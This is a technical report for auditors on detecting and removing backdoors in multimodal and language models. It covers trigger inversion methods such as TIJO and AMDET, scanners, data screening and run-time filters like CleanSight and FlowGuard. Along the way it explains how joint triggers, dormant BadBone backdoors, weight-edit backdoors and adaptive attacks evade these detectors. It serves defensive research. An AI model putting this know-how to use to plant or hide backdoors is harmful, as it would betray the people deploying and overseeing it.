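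*VL-Trojan* (2024), an older study, reports the reverse order. Its optimised image trigger worked at a low poisoning rate, but its text trigger alone did not. According to *BackdoorVLM*, that attack trained only an adapter, whereas the benchmark trained the whole language model and the connector. Training the language model may make it easier to link a word with a new response. *VL-Trojan*'s image trigger was also stronger than a patch of random noise.

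Both models in the benchmark are small and open, and Qwen has since released a newer generation. Text may not dominate to the same extent in a much larger model or in one without a separate vision encoder.

### Measuring the weights in the company's assistant

The company's assistant accepts pictures, recordings and typed questions, so there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations of triggers to test, including the one with no trigger. If a product accepts a question with a picture or a recording but never both, the auditor can treat it as two systems with four combinations each.

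In a system with three modalities, an auditor can't tell from a single positive interaction score whether it comes from a pair of triggers or from all three. The auditor should calculate CTI for each pair while the third input is clean, then compare the highest pair score with the score for all three triggers.

Sixty test inputs per combination are a reasonable start. If none of them produces the attacker's output, the success rate is probably below 5%, because a backdoor that worked 5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing on all 60. Sixty inputs are enough to find a working joint trigger, but not to compare success rates that differ by only one or two percentage points. At around 94% success, confirming a difference of 1.5 points would take roughly 4,000 independent inputs for each condition.

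The weights also depend on which triggers the auditor tests. A backdoor planted through text may have a text weight near 1 and still respond to a specially altered image, as Wang and colleagues found in *Under the Skin*. The audit report should therefore name the triggers used to measure each weight and not describe the other inputs as safe.

To use TMA and CTI when investigating a real suspicion, an auditor needs a candidate trigger for every modality involved. If the auditor has found only the image half of a joint trigger, every case they can test may score close to zero, as it would in a clean model.

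## Searching a finished model for unknown triggers

An auditor who has no candidate trigger can search for one with trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to find a single pattern that makes the model give the same output on many unrelated inputs. Such a pattern should be unusually easy to find in a backdoored model, because the trigger already provides a shortcut to the attacker's output. The search requires the model's weights and a small set of clean inputs, but not the training data.

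### Trigger inversion in one modality

The auditor picks a possible output $\tilde y$, such as the class "bus", and looks for a pattern $\delta$ that produces this output on every clean input $x$ in a set $S$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\;\ell\big(F_\theta(x\oplus\delta),\,\tilde y\big)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $x\oplus\delta$ is the input with the pattern added. The second term penalises large patterns, and some methods leave it out. The auditor doesn't know the attacker's target, so the search has to run once for every possible output.

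With images, the search can adjust each pixel a little at a time. Words are harder because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) uses an established workaround. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The search calculates the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current word's embedding $e$, then estimates how much switching to word $i$ would change the loss as $(e_i-e)^\top g$. It switches to the word with the lowest estimate. For example, if $g=(2,-1)$ and the current word is at $(0,0)$, the estimate is −3 for a word at $(-1,1)$ and +1 for a word at $(1,1)$, so the search picks the first.

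One way for the auditor to decide whether the result is suspicious is to look at the size of the pattern. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that many later studies use for comparison, finds a pattern for each class and checks whether one is much smaller than the rest. Suppose, in a model with ten classes, the median pattern covers 99 pixels, the median distance from that value is 6.5 pixels, and the pattern for "bus" covers 12. The anomaly index for "bus" is then $(99-12)/(1.48\times6.5)\approx9$, far above the usual threshold of 2.

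The other option is to look at the loss at the end of the search. A loss near zero means the pattern produces the chosen output almost every time, and with high confidence.

Judging candidate triggers by size works best when the real trigger is a small patch. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a size penalty pushes the search towards extreme changes in a few pixels, so it can't reconstruct a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. The search can also cause a false alarm by finding universal adversarial noise, a pattern that fools a clean model on most images.

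### Why separate searches miss a joint trigger

When an auditor searches only for an image trigger, the text questions paired with the images contain no trigger. If the backdoor requires triggers in both the image and the text, even the exact image trigger barely changes the loss, so the search has almost no signal to guide it. Searching for the text trigger alone fails for the same reason.

The time needed to test every combination grows quickly as modalities are added. With 1,000 candidate words and 1,000 candidate image patterns, an auditor has 2,000 candidates to test separately but one million word-image pairs. At 60 inputs per candidate or pair and 100 answers a second, the separate tests take 20 minutes and the pairs take almost seven days. Adding 1,000 candidate sounds makes a billion three-way combinations, which would take about 19 years to test.

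Testing each pair on only three inputs at first would cut the seven days to about eight hours. A joint trigger that works 90% of the time has only a 0.1% chance of failing on all three. But the search can find the real trigger only if both of its parts are on the lists. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so a list of 1,000 covers very few of them.

### How TIJO searches both inputs together

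TIJO avoids testing pairs one by one by optimising both parts of the trigger at the same time. Sur and colleagues designed it for VQA models in which a frozen object detector supplies features for 36 boxes in the picture. They assume that the detector is clean and that any backdoor is in the VQA model behind it. The search solves

$$\min_{t,\,f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,q)\sim S}\;\ell\big(F_\theta([t,q],\;D(x)+f),\;\tilde y\big)$$

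where $q$ is the question, $t$ a word placed in front of it, $D(x)$ the detector's features, and $f$ a pattern of numbers added to those features. It works as follows:

1. Choose one of the model's possible answers as the target.
2. Start with a neutral word or a padding token for $t$ and random numbers for $f$.
3. Put $t$ in front of every question, add $f$ to the features of all 36 boxes, and calculate the average loss for the target answer.
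4. Adjust $f$ along its gradient, and replace $t$ using the word-switching method described above.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 15 times and record the loss.
6. Do the same for every other possible answer, and keep the lowest loss.

If a model has 3,000 possible answers, this takes at most 45,000 optimisation steps. The number of steps depends on the number of possible answers, and no longer on the number of word-and-image pairs.

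The researchers searched for triggers in the features the detector outputs, because optimising a patch in the picture itself did not work. The detector might not draw a box around the patch, in which case the search gets no signal from it. When they forced a box there, the detector still did not preserve useful features from a random patch, and the gradient vanished.

However, $f$ may not correspond to any real picture. The researchers tried to turn their feature patterns back into image patches, but on most model designs the patches almost never activated the backdoor. The best average for any design was 27%. A feature pattern is therefore evidence that the VQA model has a weakness, but the auditor still has to find an image that exploits it.

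The search adds $f$ to every box the detector finds. Adding it only to the top-ranked box gave much worse results. For joint triggers, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.72. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The researchers believe that changing every box makes the search more likely to find the trigger.

Sur and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to separate clean from backdoored models by their lowest loss. They also tried the success rate of the reconstructed trigger, but for joint searches its AUC was only 0.53. A high success rate was not a useful warning sign because some feature patterns can also change a clean model's answers. The loss worked better, perhaps because it also depends on how confident the model is in each answer.

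### Results on TrojVQA

The researchers tested TIJO on TrojVQA, the collection of clean and backdoored models from Walmer and colleagues. The table gives the AUC for each type of backdoor. The column for earlier searches shows the best result from Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which search images, and DBS, which searches text.

| Backdoor | Best earlier search | TIJO, text only | TIJO, image only | TIJO, joint |
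|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text trigger | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Solid patch | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Joint, solid patch | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Joint, optimised patch | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All joint triggers | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The earlier searches did no better than chance on joint triggers. The joint search also detected single triggers well, so an auditor with time for only one search should choose it. It did slightly worse than TABOR on optimised patches, so an additional image-only search is worthwhile.

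Image-only TIJO reached 0.67 on joint triggers mainly because it worked on some designs, including MCAN and MMNasNet. The researchers think these designs are poorly suited to joint triggers, which would mean their backdoors respond partly to the image alone.

The search recovered the exact trigger word in 95% of text-only backdoors and 76% of joint ones. Some of the misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder" and "horrifying" for "terrifying", but others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool". The auditor should try any recovered word in real questions, along with its other forms and synonyms. The search used only one token, so these results don't show how well it would find a phrase.

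An auditor's verdicts would also be less accurate than an AUC of 0.92 suggests. At its best threshold, the classifier judged 85.6% of joint-trigger cases correctly, misjudging about one model in seven, and that was after training on hundreds of models from the same collection. A simple cut-off on the loss reached at most 81.6%, because the normal loss varies between designs. Someone auditing a single unfamiliar model would have to train several clean and deliberately backdoored copies to learn its normal loss.

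### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some clean models in TrojVQA also had a loss close to zero. Sur and colleagues call these cases natural trojans, meaning patterns that work like a backdoor trigger although nobody planted them. Natural trojans were more common in three of the ten designs, two versions of BAN and one of BUTD.

Natural trojans limit how much a better threshold can help. If two of ten clean models have the same near-zero loss as the backdoored ones, any threshold that catches the backdoored models will also flag those two. A longer search doesn't solve this, because it would also find the natural trojans.

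Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found the problem in many kinds of model. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2019. They trace natural trojans to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass, and warn that attackers could exploit them. The birthday-cake pattern in OpenCLIP probably arose in a similar way.

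To judge a positive result, the auditor can run the same search on independently trained clean models of the same design. If similar patterns produce equally low losses on those models, the pattern is probably a natural trojan. The developer should still fix it if a real input can activate it, but the pattern isn't evidence of tampering. The probability that a positive scan indicates a planted backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among such models.

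### Newer searches for CLIP models

CLIP's encoders output positions in a shared embedding space, so they have no fixed list of answers to search through, as a VQA model does. *InverTune* (2025) instead searches for an image trigger using both the image's own features and their match with text, then uses the result to repair the model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, present AMDET, a method that searches for text triggers without knowing the target. They found that backdoored text encoders normally give most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. When a trigger is present, the attention moves to the trigger, and the features of all the tokens become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET inserts an artificial embedding after the start marker and optimises it to produce this effect. Like TIJO's feature pattern,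 the embedding doesn't have to match a real word, which avoids searching through billions of phrases.

In tests on 3,600 backdoored and clean fine-tuned models based on CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP, AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.9%, which combines the share of backdoors it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. One scan took about five minutes on a consumer graphics card. AMDET also found a natural trojan, a backdoor-like pattern that no attacker planted, in OpenAI's official CLIP. To filter out such cases, it examines how the loss changes around the detected pattern. The tests covered only fixed triggers that work on any text, so a trigger that depends on context might escape detection.

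CLIP-Inspector looks for image triggers in CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning. Some contractors adapt CLIP this way, leaving both encoders frozen and training a small network that adds context to the class names for each image. A backdoor can be entirely in that small network, so scanners that check the encoders miss it.

For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector optimises a faint pattern over the whole image, using 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. It scores each class by combining the pattern's success rate and loss, and flags the model if any class scores more than two standard deviations above the average. Jindal and colleagues report that it classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. Adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and another inversion method, Pixel Backdoor, had AUCs of 0.495 and 0.687.

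The study used ten datasets with four attacks, which suggests that 40 of the 50 models were backdoored and ten were clean. If so, a scanner that flagged every model would have classified 40 correctly, compared with the 47 reported. This imbalance doesn't inflate the AUC.

The threshold must also be chosen carefully. Each test covered 50 candidate classes, always including the real target. If a clean model's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50 would be more than two standard deviations above the average about two times in three. When models already known to be clean or backdoored are available, an auditor should use them to set the threshold, as Jindal and colleagues recommend.

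### Scanning language models

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as models grew, though it needed a lot of computing power. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights, which was faster but worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

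The scanner that Microsoft described less than two weeks later avoids part of this problem by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training samples. When the scanner prompts a model with the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model may repeat fragments of those samples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by two other signs of a backdoor: unusual attention to the trigger and a sharp drop in the randomness of the answer. It needs no gradients, so it takes little computation.

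According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed malicious output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested.

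Microsoft also found that partial or misspelled triggers often work, which makes the search easier. But in the models Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. An attacker can make a backdoor more selective by adding near-misses paired with normal answers to the training data, so an auditor can't count on a partial match.

Other researchers tested how far this approach extends in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), using a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The texts were short and may not have used Microsoft's chat markers, so this tests the general idea more than the scanner itself.

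*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models that give biased output on a whole task, without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained pieces of the biased content. Their median score was slightly lower than the clean models' (0.14 compared with 0.17). Auditors should therefore read the extracted text as well as the scanner's verdict.

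*ToxScreen* (2026) offers a larger test set of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It checks whether a defence recovers the planted trigger.

The following table shows how much of this work applies to multimodal systems:

| Method | Tested on | Triggers it searches for |
|---|---|---|
| TIJO (Sur and colleagues) | VQA models with an object detector | Text, image features, or both together |
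| CLIP-Inspector (Jindal and colleagues) | CLIP, mainly with prompt tuning | Image |
| AMDET (Wang and colleagues) | Text encoders of CLIP-type models | Text |
| Scanner from Microsoft | Language models only | Text |

Only TIJO searches for a joint trigger. The TrojAI programme partly funded TIJO, but the programme's final report has no separate category for multimodal backdoors. Microsoft says it has not yet explored how its scanner could work on multimodal models.

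An auditor could adapt TIJO to the company's assistant by adding a pattern to the visual tokens and optimising it together with a word in the question. None of these studies tested this, and it has two likely problems. The assistant writes free text, so there is no complete list of outputs to try. The search may also give many false alarms on clean systems. In Wang, Bai and colleagues' connector study, optimised inputs produced the target phrase more than 80% of the time even with a clean connector, so the auditor would have to run the same search on a clean reference system and compare the losses.

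### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

All these searches examine a model in its current state, but *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor that becomes active only after the customer adapts the model.

In this threat model, the customer downloads an image classifier and adapts it with visual prompt learning. This method keeps the classifier's weights fixed and learns a border of pixels to put around every image, so that the classifier's existing classes can stand for new ones. The attacker prepares the backdoor by imitating this process, alternating between learning a border and training the classifier to respond to the trigger when the border is present. The backdoor still works after the customer learns a different border on its own data.

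Before adaptation, the trigger produced the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean classifier. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, it worked 98.7% of the time on a ResNet50 classifier, compared with 12.4% for a clean one. The border, which the customer supplies, is in effect the second part of a joint trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences, three of which were detectors. They ran the detectors on six models, two versions each of ResNet18, ResNet50 and a larger classifier called BiT.

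| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Passed all six as clean, with indices of 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | Detect | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Detect | 98–100% of its classifiers flagged the BiT models, but only 2–40% flagged the ResNets |
| NAD | Repair | The backdoor still worked 99.1% of the time on ResNet50 |
| CLP | Repair | Suppressed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
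| D-BR | Repair | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues ran all three detectors on the adapted models, with the border in place. Their paper therefore contradicts Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, which says the scans came back clean because they covered the period before activation. Yang and colleagues also attribute the failures to the backdoor being dormant, but that can't fully explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed it after adaptation.

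A scan before adaptation therefore can't show that the adapted model is free of backdoors, so the auditor has to scan again afterwards. A clean second scan is still weak evidence, since two of the three detectors missed every backdoor even after adaptation.

Unusually high accuracy on ordinary inputs may be another clue. The backdoored ResNet50 reached 91.0% on CIFAR-10 after adaptation, whereas a clean one reached only 51.6%, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures. An auditor should ask why a supposedly general model does so well on one task. But a backdoored model can also have normal accuracy. When the attacker prepared a ResNet18 with a different but related set of photographs, its accuracy was 54.2%, almost the same as the clean model's, and the backdoor still worked 97.6% of the time.

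The attack has only been tried on image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues leave CLIP for future work. It assumes that the attacker roughly knows the customer's task and that the customer follows the supplier's advice on which old class should stand for which new one. A different assignment might weaken the attack.

For the company's assistant, the auditor should scan the encoder and language model when they arrive, then the whole assistant after the contractor's tuning and again after every later update. Each scan should use the exact prompts, adapter and preprocessing that customers will use.

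Comparing a model's weights with those of its original can supplement the scans. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor that changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons and requires no retraining. The model has no poisoned samples to memorise, so a scanner that looks for leaked training data would probably miss the backdoor. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared original before deployment and after each update. Normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this tampering makes large changes to a few groups of weights. The company can make this comparison for its language model, which has a public original.

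## Screening data, filtering inputs and repairing the model

A company can defend against a backdoor by removing poisoned samples before training, blocking or cleaning triggered inputs while the model is in use, or repairing a model it already suspects. Screening requires the training data, which a company that bought a finished model won't have. Run-time filters need the model's output probabilities and sometimes its internal attention values, while repair needs the weights and a set of trusted examples.

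### Clean images and clean captions in poisoned pairs

Suppose a training set pairs an unaltered photograph of a dog with the caption "a photo of a banana". The harm comes from the pairing, so someone who reviews only the images or only the text will find nothing wrong.

Huang and colleagues, who found the birthday-cake backdoor in Conceptual Captions, tested an attack like this. They paired one picture with real captions from the dataset that mentioned bananas. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, CLIP classified that picture as "banana" every time. This is targeted poisoning rather than a true backdoor, because it affects only one picture and has no trigger, but checking each modality alone can't find it.

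An auditor can screen for poisoned pairs with a mismatch test, using a trusted image-text model to score how well each picture fits its caption and then reviewing the worst matches. An attacker who wants the audited model to link a trigger with bananas can pass this test by adding the trigger only to pictures that show bananas. Every caption is then true, but the model can still learn the link. The test can also fail if the scoring model was trained on the suspect data, since it may have learned the same link and rate a poisoned pair as a good match.

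SafeCLIP, a training method from 2024, sorts training pairs into safe and risky ones, partly by how well the image matches the caption. Huang and colleagues compared its sorting step with outlier detection. The table gives results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Poisoned pairs | Attack success | AUC, SafeCLIP | AUC, outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false caption | 100% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
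| Patch, true caption | 95.0% | 0.469 | 0.971 |
| Blended pattern, false caption | 75.9% | 0.570 | 0.999 |
| Unaltered picture, false captions | 100% | 0.817 | 1.000 |

SafeCLIP did no better than chance when the captions were true, which is expected because it looks for mismatches between images and captions. It also did badly on the blended pattern, even though those captions were false.

### Finding outliers in the embedding space

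Outlier detection ignores whether the caption fits and relies on the trace described earlier, that poisoned images tend to be far from their nearest neighbours in a random batch. Some clean images are also isolated, so Huang and colleagues got slightly better results on most ResNet-50 tests by comparing each image's distance with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

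Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. If an image is 0.9 from its 16th nearest neighbour, and each of its 16 nearest neighbours is 0.45 from its own 16th, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A variant called DAO, used in the table above, also adjusts for how the data spreads out around each neighbour.

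The auditor then removes the highest-scoring pairs and trains a new model on the rest. In the original ResNet-50 models, attacks succeeded 67% to 100% of the time. After the researchers removed 10% of the pairs and retrained, success fell below 1% for most triggers and was slightly higher for two. Removing 1% was enough for the patch, and 5% was enough for the other triggers.

Clean accuracy hardly changed, partly because many of the removed pairs were useless, such as pictures with the text "this image is no longer available". But these models classified only about 17% of ordinary test images correctly to begin with, so a company with a much more accurate model should measure the drop in accuracy for itself.

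Most of the removed pairs will be clean. The researchers had 2.3 million pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 were poisoned. If an auditor removes the highest-scoring 1%, or 23,000 pairs, at least 99% of those are clean. A high score is a reason to leave a pair out, but it is very weak evidence that the person who supplied the pair poisoned it.

The screening itself took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, while two other detection methods took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. But before screening, the auditor has to train a CLIP model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours, and afterward has to train another on the cleaned data.

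There are also some practical limits:

- **Encoder.** Screening with a vision transformer was less reliable. Huang and colleagues suggest screening with a ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder the company wants.
- **Heavy poisoning.** At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch of 1,024 has about 102 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16th neighbour may well be poisoned too. The researchers report that detection still works at this rate, but an auditor who suspects heavy poisoning should also try smaller batches.
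- **Text triggers.** All the tests used poisoned images, so they don't show whether the method finds a trigger word in a caption.
- **Changing links.** Conceptual Captions is a list of web links, and many have expired. Someone who takes over an expired address can put a new picture behind an old caption, so the auditor has to screen the files the company actually downloaded.

### Screening instruction-tuning data

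An item of instruction-tuning data usually contains an image, a question and an answer. An answer such as "yes" says too little about the image for a mismatch test to work. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, look instead at what the poisoned items do to a model's attention. Their method, BYE (short for Believe Your Eyes), works as follows:

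1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including any poisoned items.
2. Run each item through the tuned model and record how its attention is spread over the image tokens when it starts to answer.
3. Calculate the entropy of that spread in every layer, and keep the layers in which the items fall into two clearly separate groups.
4. Average each item's entropy over those layers and remove the group with the lower average.
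5. Fine-tune the model again on the remaining items.

Entropy is $-\sum_t a_t \ln a_t$, where $a_t$ is the share of attention that image token $t$ receives. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so the entropy is 6.4 if they all receive equal attention. If four tokens covering a patch receive 90% of it and the others share the rest, the entropy is 2.2.

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, and reported attack success rates close to zero with no loss of normal performance. BYE needs no trusted data, which helps a company that has only scraped items. But it needs access to the model's attention values, and the company has to pay for fine-tuning twice.

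BYE is designed mainly for patch triggers. A trigger that covers the whole picture may not concentrate attention on a few tokens, and a trigger word in the question may not change attention to the image. Because BYE splits the data into two groups, it also produces a "lower" group even when every item is clean. The rule for choosing layers should guard against this, but the auditor should first run BYE on a trusted dataset to see how much it would remove.

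### CleanSight: filtering inputs by their attention

If screening misses the poisoned samples, or the training data was never available, the company can still filter inputs at run time. CleanSight, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, uses the shift of attention from text to image that they observed in backdoored models.

The shift is easiest to detect in the layers where the language model combines image and text. Earlier researchers located these layers by blocking attention between the two, one layer at a time, and measuring how much worse the answers became. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image starts to influence the text around layer 10 and does so most strongly in layers 12 to 14. CleanSight monitors layers 10 to 12.

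Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately. For head $h$ in layer $l$, CleanSight compares the attention given to the image with the attention given to the user's prompt:

$$S^{l,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha^{l,h}_{j}}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha^{l,h}_{j}}$$

where $\alpha^{l,h}_j$ is the attention that the model gives to token $j$ as it produces the next word. If the image gets 10% of a head's attention and the prompt gets 40%, the ratio is 0.25. If a trigger reverses those shares, the ratio rises to 4.

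LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer, so three layers give 96 ratios. CleanSight compares them with their means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ on 200 clean inputs:

$$d=\left\lVert\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

A clean input typically scores about $\sqrt{96}\approx 10$. If a trigger moves 20 of the heads by ten standard deviations each, the score rises to about 46. CleanSight flags any input that scores above the 99th percentile of clean-input scores.

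When the defense flags an input, it finds every image token that gets more than a set amount of attention from any head in layer 12, then reduces attention to those tokens to almost zero in all later layers, rather than refusing to answer. The model can often still give a sensible answer because it has already absorbed some information from the picture by then.

The table shows results on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. The ZIP filter blurs the picture and then restores it with an image generator.

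| Trigger or attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ZIP | ASR, CleanSight | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 80.5% | 0% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 84.8% | 0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Hidden message (ISSBA) | 98.8% | 74.2% | 0% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 100% | 7.0% | 0% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 85.9% | 3.1% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
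| VLOOD | 100% | 95.3% | 0% | 53.7% | 65.0% |

TrojVLM was the hardest to stop. It leaves most of the normal answer intact, and Zhang and colleagues think it therefore shifts attention less.

Most of the rates match whole numbers out of 256, so the true rate could be about 1% where the reported ASR is 0%. The VLOOD attack is an exception to the claim that clean performance stays almost the same. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.3% on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. CleanSight should change a clean answer only when it raises a false alarm, so this drop suggests many false alarms. But accuracy on VQAv2 rose by 11 points for the same attack, which is equally hard to explain.

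Accurate detection matters because pruning lowers clean accuracy, which fell by about 9 to 14 points when the researchers pruned every input without checking it first. The choice of tokens also matters, because the attacks still worked almost every time when the researchers removed 90% of the image tokens at random.

### CleanSight with fewer poisoned samples

Zhang and colleagues also tried much lower poisoning rates than the 50% in their main tests. Each cell shows the ASR before and after CleanSight:

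| Poisoned pairs | Patch | Blended picture | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (50%) | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| 300 (10%) | 98.8% → 0% | 92.6% → 0% | 37.1% → 0.03% |
| 30 (1%) | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 57.0% → 2.3% |
| 3 (0.1%) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

With 30 poisoned pairs, CleanSight still detected at least 97% of triggered inputs, so a backdoor doesn't need thousands of poisoned samples to leave a visible trace in the attention. The last row provides no evidence about the defence, because three samples were too few to create a backdoor. In a dataset of 200,000 items, a rate of 0.1% would be 200 samples, which could easily be enough to create one. Nobody has tested CleanSight there.

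The false alarm rate in these tests was between 1% and 7%, although a threshold at the 99th percentile should give about 1%. With only 200 clean inputs, that threshold depends on the two or three most unusual ones. A company with more clean inputs should use them.

### Attackers who know about CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against adaptive attackers, who knew how it works and added one of three penalties during backdoor training. The first kept the attention ratios near normal, the second kept both the ratios and the overall score $d$ near normal, and the third spread attention evenly over the image so that no tokens would stand out for pruning.

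CleanSight reduced the success rate of the patch and blended attacks to 0% in every case. The hidden-message attack did best. With the ratio penalty, CleanSight missed 7% of the attack's triggered inputs, and the attack worked 7.4% of the time. With the score penalty, CleanSight missed 8%, and the attack worked 4.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% without the defence. Triggered inputs that get past the detector therefore seem to work about as often as they would without the defence.

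The researchers argue that an attacker can't hide the attention shift completely without destroying the backdoor. Their results support this for the three penalties they tried, but none of them targeted detection and pruning together. An attacker might also find a better way to train around the defence.

All the triggers were in images. A trigger word in the question might lower the ratio of image to text attention, and CleanSight could detect this because $d$ measures changes in both directions. But pruning image tokens would leave the trigger word in place. For a joint trigger, pruning the image part might stop the backdoor, though this is untested.

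CleanSight also assumes that the original vision encoder and language model are clean and that the attacker changed only the connector or an adapter, which fits the case of the company's tuning contractor. In a test with a LoRA adapter, the setup closest to the company's assistant, CleanSight cut the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.8% to 59.3%. It also worked on newer models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, where the attack success rate was 0% in every test. To use CleanSight on recordings, the company would have to find the layers where sound influences text and collect a separate set of clean inputs.

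### FlowGuard: comparing what each input contributes

In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) present FlowGuard, a filter that doesn't examine attention. They designed it against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

FlowGuard draws on partial information decomposition, which divides the information two sources give about an outcome into what both share, what is unique to one of them, and what is synergistic, meaning that it appears only when the sources are combined. An exact calculation isn't practical for a large model, so FlowGuard uses simpler measures based on the first word of the answer.

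It runs the model three times, with the question alone, with the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with the real question and image together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first word. With $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_m$ for the text-only, image-only and combined runs, the measures are:

$$U_v=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\Vert P_t),\quad U_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\Vert P_v),\quad R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\Vert P_v),\quad S=\tfrac12\big(H(P_t)+H(P_v)\big)-H(P_m)$$

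$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\mathrm{JSD}$ measure how different two probability distributions are, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. $U_v$ is high when adding the image changes the prediction a lot, and $U_t$ is high when adding the real question does. $R$ is high when the separate runs agree. The synergy $S$ is positive when the combined run has lower entropy than the average of the separate runs. If the separate runs have entropies of 4 and 3 bits and the combined run has 1.5, then $S=3.5-1.5=2$ bits. If the combined run has 4.5, then $S=-1$ bit.

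FlowGuard learns the normal range of these four numbers from 10,000 harmless questions about pictures, although about 2,000 were enough. It then blocks inputs with unusual combinations of them.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most successful jailbreak worked 96.0% of the time without a defence and 8.7% with FlowGuard. No jailbreak succeeded more than 14.2% of the time with FlowGuard. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 79.4% to 77.1%, and 2.4% of harmless inputs caused false alarms. Each check took about 1.3 seconds. FlowGuard needs only next-word probabilities, so it can also work with some commercial models whose weights are private. On GPT-4.1-mini, which gives customers only the most likely words and their probabilities, jailbreaks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average with FlowGuard.

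None of the nine jailbreak methods in the study involves a planted backdoor, so it is unknown how well FlowGuard works against backdoors. The formulas suggest that this would depend on the type of backdoor.

**An image trigger** would appear in both the image-only run and the combined run. If it makes the model almost certain of the first word in both runs, the entropy might be 0.1 bits in each. With 4 bits for the question alone, $S$ is 1.95, almost the same as in the normal example above. $U_v$ would be high, but an ordinary picture that settles a question can also raise it.

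A joint trigger might be easier to detect. Neither separate run contains both parts of the trigger, so the attacker's answer appears only in the combined run, and both $U_v$ and $U_t$ should rise sharply.
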